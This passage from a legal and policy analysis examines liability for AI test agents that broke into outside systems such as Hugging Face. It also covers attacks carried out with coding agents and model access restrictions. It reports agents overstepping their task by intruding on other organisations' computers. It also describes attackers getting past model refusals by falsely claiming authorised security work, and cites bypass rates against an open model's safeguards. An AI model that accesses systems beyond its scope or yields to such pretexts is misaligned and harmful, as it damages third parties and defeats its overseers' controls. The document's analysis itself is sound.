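A better route might be wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing what they deliberately avoided finding out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness, so showing that a defendant was reckless is not enough. The doctrine is also a substitute for knowledge, and a defendant could argue that the CFAA's word "intentionally" requires more than knowledge.

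The evidence against OpenAI is much stronger on recklessness than on wilful blindness. Staff let the tests continue after the June warning and restarted them after the July outage. But they also investigated, and their findings concerned OpenAI's own network. The internal team's sightings in May are more damaging, though a prosecutor would still have to show that someone suspected intrusions elsewhere and chose not to look. Anthropic's mistaken belief that its test machines were offline points to carelessness rather than wilful blindness.

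The agents' written reasoning probably does not prove the company's intent either. Some of OpenAI's agents noted that the attack was outside their task. If a person had written that, it would be excellent evidence of intent, but an agent is not a person under the CFAA, at least on the Ninth Circuit's recent reading. An agent's transcript can show what the company would have learned by reading it, but only what an employee knew or intended is likely to count as the company's own knowledge or intent.

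A criminal charge on the known facts of the July incidents would be an ambitious extension of the law. Alston & Bird point out that ignored warnings and disabled controls could change the result. Each disclosed incident also makes the next one easier to foresee, but the CFAA still does not cover a laboratory that foresees a risk of intrusion and takes it.

### Who "accessed" the computer?

Access, like intent, can be hard to attribute, because an agent's maker and its user are often different people. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered this problem in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts, even when customers wanted it there. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to comply, but the Ninth Circuit vacated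 that order on 4 August.

Much depended on the assistant's design, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports Perplexity's argument that none of its computers had accessed Amazon's servers. The judges agreed that the user had accessed them, with the assistant's help. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that they called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

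The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence so far. They considered the CFAA and California's equivalent, and left open claims based on contract or tort (civil wrongs). They also indicated that the result might differ if a company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. Many agents already run on their provider's computers, so a court could reach a different result if the same user made the same request through another product.

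*Amazon v. Perplexity* offers little protection to a laboratory that tests its own agent. If an agent is a tool, whoever uses it is the one accessing the target, and in OpenAI's tests no customer had asked for anything. OpenAI built the agents, set their tasks and ran them, so the reasoning that protected Perplexity seems to make OpenAI the party that "accessed" Hugging Face. A court could still object that nobody "uses" a tool to do something they tried to stop it from doing, but that objection is about intent.

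Wu thinks the location of the software is a poor criterion and proposes asking whom the agent was acting for. An agent that follows its user's instructions should be presumed to share the user's permission to enter a site, unless its provider uses the visit for its own purposes. This is a sensible rule for shopping assistants. For a laboratory test, it gives the same answer as the Ninth Circuit's approach, because the agent was acting for the laboratory, which had no permission to pass on.

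Suppose a customer asks a commercial agent to find a cheap hotel, and the agent breaks into a hotel's database to compare prices. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the customer may have accessed the database, but did not intend to. The provider didn't intend it either, and may not have "accessed" anything. It is quite possible that nobody has violated the CFAA, even though the Act was meant to prevent exactly this kind of intrusion. Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, expects courts to examine more closely what providers do to help their users, and sees no clear line at which a provider becomes responsible.

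### Negligence and other civil claims

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA also lets victims sue. They need less proof than a prosecutor, but they still have to show a violation, so the problem of intent remains. The section also excludes claims for negligent design or manufacture of software. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* therefore considers negligence under state law, where the victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused damage.

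Intent is irrelevant to negligence. Courts sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a person is careless if

*B* < *p* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *p* the chance of harm without it and *L* the size of the harm. If each of the six break-ins in Anthropic's 141,006 test runs cost its victims $1 million, an invented figure, the expected harm was only about $43 a run but $6 million over all the runs. Confirming once that a set of practice machines is offline would cost far less. An omitted check of that kind looks careless even though any single run was very unlikely to cause harm.

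Damage may be harder to prove than carelessness. Many states do not let a victim recover purely financial losses from a stranger in a negligence claim. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost income after a gas leak. Most of Hugging Face's costs presumably came from investigating and replacing credentials, and OpenAI could argue that these are purely financial. If an agent deleted a victim's data, the victim might have a better claim, though courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose.

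California also has a computer crime statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The knowledge standard and the coverage of indirect access both suit a stray agent somewhat better than the CFAA does. A plaintiff must still show knowledge, but wilful blindness is a more natural argument for knowledge than for the intent that the CFAA requires.

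Since January 2026, under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the other elements of a claim, and a laboratory can still argue that it did not know of the access or could not have foreseen it. In a negligence case, the change may be quite small, because a company that carelessly released a dangerous system was already unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the system acted on its own.

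### Developers, operators and test contractors

The operator, meaning whoever gives the agent its task and runs it, usually faces the most legal risk. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko says that a company is fully liable for its security testing tool even if a third party's model powers it. Kolochenko warns that suing the model's developer afterwards rarely works because the contract's disclaimers tend to be enforceable. "Fully liable" is probably right for civil claims but too strong for criminal charges, which require a guilty state of mind.

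Those disclaimers bind only the parties that agreed to them. A hospital whose records an agent has copied never signed the developer's terms, so it could still sue the developer for negligence. It would have to show that the developer's own conduct was careless, perhaps because the company knew its model tended to go outside its assigned scope and sold it for security work without a warning. When a developer tests its own model, it is also the operator, so the victim doesn't need to divide the blame between two companies.

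Anthropic's four incidents also involved a contractor, Irregular, which had built the practice environments. Neither company seems to have intended any access, so the CFAA is a poor fit for both. Irregular might be liable for negligence if it was responsible for isolating the environments and failed to do so, and Anthropic might be liable if it ran the agents without checking the isolation. Their contract can settle which of them pays, but it cannot reduce what a victim may claim. In California, if both were negligent, a victim can claim its full financial loss from either company, provided that loss is recoverable at all. The company that pays can then seek a share from the other.

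### Suits and investigations since July 2026

The known legal actions over these incidents are civil suits and state investigations. No criminal charges against a laboratory are known. Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, had not sued when others began to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes Tyler Whitmer, founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), who suggests "structural reasons" for this without saying what they are. A company that depends on good relations with AI laboratories may well see little advantage in suing one.

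LASST sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST claims OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. The suit combines California's computer crime statute with its Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek an injunction against unlawful business practices. LASST wants a ban on further unauthorised access and asks for no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

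LASST was not hacked, so it has to show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the incident. This claim is plausible, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sue after diverting resources to respond to a threat to its mission. Proving knowledge is harder. On the question of access, being in state court helps LASST, because the Ninth Circuit's reading of California's statute does not bind state judges.

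State officials had already begun to act. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early August, telling it to preserve evidence. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena later that month. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a court in September to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) reports that California served its own subpoena at the end of September.

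California then sued OpenAI on 16 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, writes that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about its tests. It seeks an injunction, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has.

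These claims do not depend on whether OpenAI intentionally accessed anything. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. When a California appeals court applied public nuisance law to lead paint in 2017, it required proof that the manufacturers had known of the hazard they were creating. That may be why the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" testing models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's records of earlier incidents are much better evidence that it knew of a general hazard than that it knew of a particular break-in. The state may find it harder to show that intrusions into particular organisations interfered with a right that the public shares.

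The fines alone may matter little. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, they would come to

80 × $2,500 = $200,000.

The total could be far larger if the court instead counted every person a misleading statement reached. An injunction that changed how OpenAI runs its tests would probably cost the company more than the lower figure.

Another suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Three other groups joined it in November. The complaint cites the break-ins as early examples of a much wider danger from systems that their makers cannot control. This broader case is harder to win, because a court can more easily order a company to isolate its test machines than to work out how to control advanced AI.

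### What protects a tester who means well

The CFAA's main offences have no exception for good motives. A researcher who breaks into a hospital's live website to warn the hospital has intentionally accessed it without authorisation. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline such cases if the person was doing good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as testing done solely to investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used primarily to improve security. Someone who finds a flaw to extort money does not qualify.

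The same policy requires prosecutors to conclude, before charging access without authorisation, that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A laboratory whose agents strayed while it thought they were confined to practice machines did not know those facts. The policy would therefore discourage a prosecution even if a court might accept a looser theory of intent.

The policy gives a defendant no rights in court, it doesn't bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs, and the department can change it without asking Congress. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to give priority to CFAA cases in which someone "utilizes AI" to break into or harm a computer unlawfully. This clause, as Cohen and colleagues quote it, does not revoke the 2022 policy. The department can prioritise cases of illegal hacking with AI and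 still decline to prosecute honest researchers, but a tester would be wise to check the department's current manual before relying on the 2022 policy.

A president cannot create a crime by executive order, so Cohen and colleagues overstate the order's effect when they write that companies may now face legal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order's wording also better fits an agent that someone has aimed at a target, since to "utilize" AI to break into a computer and "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully both suggest a purpose. The order is more likely to lead prosecutors to spend more time on people who use agents to break into computers.

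A safe harbour can protect a tester more reliably than prosecutors' restraint if the owner states that research under its policy is authorised. The tester then has a direct answer to a charge of access without authorisation, whoever brings it. Without that statement, a promise not to sue gives less protection. It may bind the owner as a contract, or because the tester reasonably relied on it, but it doesn't make the access authorised or bind a prosecutor.

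Neither form covers another company's computers, such as a supplier's online service. If Cathedral's agents entered such a service, Cathedral could say it honestly believed Anthropic was able to give permission. That might count in Cathedral's favour under the Justice Department's policy, depending on what it knew about who owned the service, but the supplier could still sue.

### The United Kingdom and Portugal

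In the United Kingdom, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to do something while intending to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that this offence would cover a case like OpenAI's, because OpenAI apparently did not intend the access. The firm suggests that the law may not cover people who negligently or recklessly release a system that causes harm.

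Section 3 of the Act contains a recklessness rule, but it has much the same limitation as the American one. A person can commit the offence by being reckless about whether an act will impair a computer, but only if they know at the time that the act is unauthorised. A laboratory that wrongly believes its agents are attacking only practice machines lacks that knowledge. So in both countries, recklessness can satisfy the requirement about harm but not the requirement about the intrusion itself.

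For an aimed agent, British law is stricter than American practice. Section 1 requires no damage and has no defence for security research, so the hospital researcher would commit an offence and have to rely on prosecutors deciding that charging them was not in the public interest. The government began reviewing the Act in 2021. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said it was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities within certain safeguards. Researchers cannot rely on that defence until Parliament enacts it. Mishcon de Reya warns that criminals may pose as defenders. That is a good reason for a defence to depend on what the tester did as well as on what they say they intended.

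Portugal already exempts some security research from punishment, even without the system owner's consent, under an article added to its cybercrime law by a decree-law of December 2025. The researcher must be looking only for flaws they did not create, and must aim to improve security by disclosing them. They may not seek any financial gain beyond normal professional pay. They must do no more than is necessary to detect the flaw, and must report immediately to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They must also keep any data confidential and delete it within ten days of the repair. The law rules out several methods, including denial-of-service attacks, phishing, password theft and malicious software.

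Under these rules, a person who shows that one patient's results are visible to another and then stops might be exempt. An agent could easily lose the exemption for its operator. If the agent finds a password in the first record it opens and logs in to see how far it can get, it has probably done more than was necessary and may have used a forbidden method. The operator would need a harness that prevents those steps, because the exemption depends on how the test was carried out.

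A laboratory's stray agent would not qualify, because it enters the system to finish a task, not to find and report a flaw, and the laboratory may not discover the intrusion for months. In Portugal, as in Britain and the United States, the laboratory's defence would be that nobody at the laboratory meant to enter the system.

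## Can restricting models and tools limit misuse?

Criminal law can punish people who use agents to attack other people's computers, but usually only after a break-in, and only if investigators can identify them. AI companies and governments have therefore tried to keep capable models away from attackers. These restrictions also keep out some defenders, and they become much less effective once anyone can download a similarly capable model.

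### Deliberate attacks

Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, in mid-September 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used the agent against about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The campaign falls below A5 on the autonomy scale because people chose the targets. The agent also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not exist.

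A case from June 2026 required far less skill. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a server he had broken into. The server's owner found his files and gave them to the researchers. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the files held more than 1,000 agent sessions and documented break-ins at at least 14 companies. The attacker mostly gave vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest. The logs contain no evidence that he made money, and Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, reports that he tried and failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency.

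Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Criminals broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A lone activist copied about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform that manages election campaigns.

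These cases show that attackers use agents, but not how often, and Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to agents. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and it can observe only the use of its own models. It banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but the number of banned accounts is a poor measure of the number of victims.

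### True and false claims of authorisation

The espionage group told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was testing defences. The amateur claimed to be doing authorised red teaming or security research. Help Net Security points out that thousands of professionals truthfully describe their work this way every day. The provider does not see the contract behind such a claim, and usually only the target could confirm that one exists.

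A filter that judges customers by what they say will therefore stop many honest ones. Suppose that 10,000 customers claim to have permission and 100 of them are lying. These numbers are invented, as is the filter, which catches 90% of the liars and wrongly stops 5% of the honest customers. It stops

0.90 × 100 = 90 attackers and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 honest testers.

Although the filter looks accurate, it stops more than five honest testers for each attacker, because few of the people who claim to be testers are lying. A provider might accept that ratio if one attacker can rob 14 companies, but stopping the 495 honest testers also interrupts work that protects others.

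A customer's later actions are better evidence of whether the target agreed to a test than the customer's initial claims. In the amateur's sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, mostly when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, which no genuine client hires a tester to do. But he already had the data by then, and most of the blocks did not stop him for long.

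A genuine record as a researcher doesn't show that someone can be trusted either. One extortionist in Anthropic's September report claimed that two of the companies they had broken into and extorted had also paid them bug bounties, of $2,000 and $5,000, for security research.

### Release to selected partners

The strictest restriction in use is to give a model only to chosen organisations. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The programme aimed to let its partners find flaws before attackers had a similar model.

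Limiting a model to invited users shuts out nearly all criminals. In its September report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models; the attackers it caught had used its less capable ones. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. These findings are some evidence that the restriction worked, though Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

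Restricting a model to selected partners also keeps it from small security teams and most volunteer maintainers. They may receive reports of flaws that a partner found, but they cannot run the model on their own code or use it to check a repair. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, not only to those chosen by a few companies. Z.ai sells a competing product, but its objection is fair, because laboratories would often not think to invite the people who maintain widely used software.

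A partner programme also works only while rivals offer nothing similar. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that within a month of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten runs, while Mythos Preview managed three. With so few runs, a difference of one is very weak evidence that Mythos Preview is more capable. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without restricted models.

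### Identity checks

A less strict approach is to loosen the limits on security work for users who apply and pass a check, as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. A provider that knows who its users are can allow more. In June 2026, OpenAI made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive.

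Identity checks mainly stop people who cannot risk giving their name, such as opportunists looking for easy targets. They also give investigators a lead. They are less effective against a government that can set up a real company or a criminal using someone else's account. Anthropic describes a month-long campaign that ran entirely on access stolen from its customers, so an identity check would have found a real, innocent account holder.

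Among defenders, independent researchers who work under a pseudonym and newcomers with no employer to vouch for them are the most likely to lose access to restricted models and tools. A programme that asks for a record of past discoveries would exclude many of the first-time finders who received most of the credits for flaws in 2026.

Nor does a check on the user show that the target has agreed to a test.

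### Refusals and classifiers

Providers also train models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers to detect dangerous ones. These measures apply to every user of a hosted model, so they stop careless and unskilled attackers in particular. Providers can also divert a request to another model instead of blocking it. Kashif reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 passes risky requests to the less capable Claude Opus. The amateur had used Opus for his break-ins, so the weaker model may still be capable enough to do harm.

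Defenders encounter refusals most often when they need a working proof. Semgrep found that harnesses which prove a flaw by producing a crash or exploit were the hardest to use, because models refuse this work for users without trusted access. A researcher whose model refuses has to write the proof by hand, send a weaker report or switch models.

Refusals can do the most damage during an attack, when defenders have little time to apply for an exemption. Hugging Face had this problem in July, and its staff turned to an open-weight model, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) identifies as GLM-5.2. OpenAI's agents were running with their safeguards off, so the refusals restricted only the defenders.

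The OALABS researchers similarly argue against broader refusals because defenders would lose more than attackers, who can move to older or less restrictive models. This argument is persuasive as long as those models are good enough for the attack. It was less persuasive in 2025, when open-weight models were further behind.

### Export controls and early access for the government

In June 2026, the US government itself began to restrict models, using export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreign countries and people. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used these controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

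Withdrawing a model cuts off every customer who relied on it, whatever their purpose. For 19 days, neither an attacker nor a hospital's security team could use the model, but the attacker could wait while the hospital still had to defend itself. Foreign defenders are the most exposed to this kind of order because export rules exist to limit what reaches them. Many of them protect software that Americans also use.

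The order could not affect models already downloaded or models from other countries. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the withdrawal. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* rates GLM-5.2 equal to Mythos at one task. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, covered a wider range of skills and found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. So anyone who switched to GLM-5.2 during those 19 days probably lost some capability, but not much by the standards of a year earlier.

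An executive order of the same month called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before their release. Early access does not itself restrict anyone else's use, but if a company postpones its release in the meantime, attackers and ordinary defenders both wait up to a month while government agencies can test the model and prepare. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

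That description seems right if a company cannot safely decline a request from a government that has just forced a competitor to withdraw its products. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot judge how officials weigh the loss to defenders.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

All of these restrictions depend on control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the model's weights. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this loss is permanent. The developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and others can remove its safeguards. Publishing the weights also lets a hospital run the model on its own machines without sending code or patient data to an outside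 company.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, four months after Mythos Preview reached its first partners. It first held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model's security controls and gave selected partners access. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the model. In these tests, attackers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

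Anthropic also compared how often the two models could build a complete exploit for flaws in browser engines. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the counts behind the percentages:

- GLM-5.3: 50 / 410 ≈ 12%
- Mythos Preview: 56 / 410 ≈ 14%

If every attempt were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 in Mythos Preview's. Repeated attempts on the same flaw are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The data therefore cannot show which model is better. The comparison also covers only one skill, so it does not show that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws in unfamiliar code or at carrying an attack through a whole network.

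Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open weights as dangerous. However, Lbath and colleagues report that CAISI, which does not sell models, also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier. Other estimates of the lag are mostly longer:

| Source | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months (range 5.4 to 10) |
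| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability | About 4 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | First unaided discovery in real software, with most reports correct | About 10 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | The same, at expert correctness | About 14 months |

The two longest figures are upper limits because they run until someone published a result from using an open-weight model on real software, which may be long after the model became capable of it. Benchmarks avoid that delay but measure performance on prepared tasks. AISI considers its long simulated attacks weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them, and none includes active defenders.

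The lag also seems to be shrinking. AISI measured 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. It warned in July that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks. An open-weight model that followed the trend at a distance of eight months would have needed about

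7 + 8 = 15 months

to catch up. GLM-5.3 took four, at least at building browser exploits. An average lag is evidently a poor guide to how long one particular lead will last.

Price also matters because an attacker can make up for a lower success rate with more attempts. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For two open-weight models, it estimates about $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro made the least progress.

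### Have attackers switched?

A capable model without effective safeguards does not necessarily lead to more attacks. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed on 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

It weakens the case a little. A month is a short time to discover an intrusion, investigate it and publish the findings; Anthropic took about two months to report the 2025 espionage campaign after detecting it. Investigators also have less evidence when someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine. No provider has a record of the requests, as the provider of a hosted model may, and the victim usually sees only the attack. Misuse of open-weight models could therefore grow for some time before public evidence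 of it appeared.

The best available evidence of which models criminals use is a set of prompt logs that attackers accidentally exposed and Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these attackers mostly used closed models. This suggests that providers' safeguards still matter, because many attackers have not switched to open models. But the researchers searched for traces of applications such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which normally run on closed models, so they would have missed many users of open ones. The study also predates the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

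### Why the evidence for access controls is weak

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed defences. They call the evidence strong if the defence has measurably improved security in large-scale use, a second organisation or several years of data confirm the improvement, and the result does not come only from a vendor. They call it moderate if it includes a measured outcome on real software that does not come only from a vendor, and weak otherwise.

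Access controls on models have a weak grade because nobody has published a measurement of their effect on misuse, though nobody has shown that they fail either. Companies have introduced identity checks, but open-weight models followed the restricted ones within months. The only defence with a strong grade is writing software in languages that rule out common memory errors. Such errors made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android system in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025. However, nobody has tested this defence against attackers who use language models.

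Providers could fairly easily improve the evidence. Anthropic's 832 bans would be more informative if the company also published how many accounts did security work, how many of those had passed its verification, and what share of each group it later banned. A lower ban rate among verified accounts would not prove that verification had stopped anyone, since honest people are more likely to apply. A sudden fall in misuse after verification began would be better evidence, unless the company had also changed how it detects misuse at that time.

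Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting frontier models delays the spread of these abilities "by months only", and that defenders should assume attackers have them. They label this a deduction that has not been tested against the records. Planning on that assumption is sensible, because underestimating attackers harms a defender more than overestimating them. But the delay from restricting models is still worth having, even if it lasts only months.

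### What a delay can buy

By September, Project Glasswing had enabled defenders to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Finding a flaw protects nobody until users have the repair. If *L* is the length of the delay, a flaw is out of attackers' reach in time only if

time to find + time to repair + time to install ≤ *L*.

The Zero Day Initiative's yearly median repair times, reported earlier, were 96 to 119 days. A delay of four months, or about 120 days, would therefore leave 1 to 24 days to find the flaw and install the patch. Large organisations can take more than six months to patch nine in ten computers, so many of their machines would still be exposed when the delay ended. A delay of eight months would leave 121 to 144 days, which is still not enough for the slowest organisations.

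The Chrome web browser is repaired much faster. Its median repair time for vulnerabilities reported by outsiders was 36 to 45 days in 2026, which leaves at least 75 days of a four-month delay for distributing the update. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which silent automatic updates reached half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. A short delay therefore helps organisations most if they can already repair and update quickly, and it does almost nothing for owners of hospital equipment that nobody updates.

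This supports giving early access to the makers of widely used software, as Project Glasswing did, but it also shows that the programme needed more people to review and repair code. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Another month of exclusive access would have added more flaws to their queue than they could have patched in that time. Paying for more review and repair would probably have made better use of the same delay.

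Some work done during the delay stays useful after it ends. For example, attackers cannot exploit code that has been removed, whichever model they have. Lbath and colleagues advise those with early access to start with their most exposed code. They describe a vendor that used a language model on OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, to remove a fifth of the code that strangers could reach before logging in.

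If the leading closed models stay several months ahead of open-weight models, defenders with access to them get a new head start with each generation. This head start protects defenders only against abilities that open-weight models don't yet have, and it shrinks if the gap narrows.

### Should developers publish their harnesses?

A company can restrict its model and still publish the harness around it. Many companies have published either a harness or a set of written audit instructions that serves much the same purpose. Semgrep's survey includes projects from Anthropic, Cloudflare, Google, Cisco and Visa. Cloudflare's engineers needed about six weeks to build theirs, but a volunteer maintainer can copy one of these projects in an afternoon.

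Publishing a harness also lets outsiders check what it does. Galea Curmi and Wilde could compare models because the harness they used was public. Without such tests, buyers would have to rely on success rates from vendors, who often measure success differently. Publication also lets other people keep a project going. Anthropic no longer maintains its harness, but Semgrep maintains its own version.

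The main argument against publication is that attackers can copy the same files. A harness may help them more than it helps well-equipped defenders. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, richer instructions and context helped a small open-weight model far more than they helped GPT-5.5. People who cannot get the best models, including volunteers never invited to a partner programme and criminals whose accounts a provider has closed, may therefore gain the most from a good harness.

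Anthropic reports that public attack frameworks now reproduce much of the structure that the 2025 espionage group had to build for itself. One criminal ran an open-source penetration-testing platform against live websites without supervision. The platform's developers presumably intended it for testers with permission, but it worked just as well on targets that had not agreed.

Keeping harnesses secret would stop fewer attackers than this suggests. The espionage group had the skill to build its own framework, and the amateur broke into 14 companies with ordinary coding agents and vague requests. EvoHunt and AgentFlow show that agents can write much of an audit procedure or a harness. Withholding a harness mostly affects people who have the skill to use one but lack the time or knowledge to build it, and there are probably many of them among both attackers and defenders.

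Restrictions should depend on what the harness does. A harness that audits source code needs a copy of the code, and it can stop once it has produced a report or a patch. An attacker can misuse the report, but still has to find a vulnerable system, get in and take something. Anthropic considers using AI across all of those steps more dangerous than using it only to develop exploits. A framework that takes a company's address, breaks in and continues the attack automates the steps that do the damage. Penetration testers have a legitimate use for such a framework, and because they have clients and contracts, they can prove who they are to a supplier more easily than a volunteer maintainer can.

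There is therefore a strong case for publishing audit harnesses and a much weaker one for publishing complete attack frameworks. Restrictions on models used to make this choice less important, because a harness that builds exploits was of little use if the model refused to write them. Because of GLM-5.3, anyone who publishes a harness should now expect some people to run it on a capable model with no working safeguards.

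## Which rules would protect organisations outside a test?

Limiting who can use an agent does little to protect outside organisations when the people running it are authorised to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models when agents broke into other organisations' systems. In such cases, protection has to come from rules about how people run tests. Both companies announced changes to their procedures in late August 2026, some already in effect and others only planned.

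### Before the test

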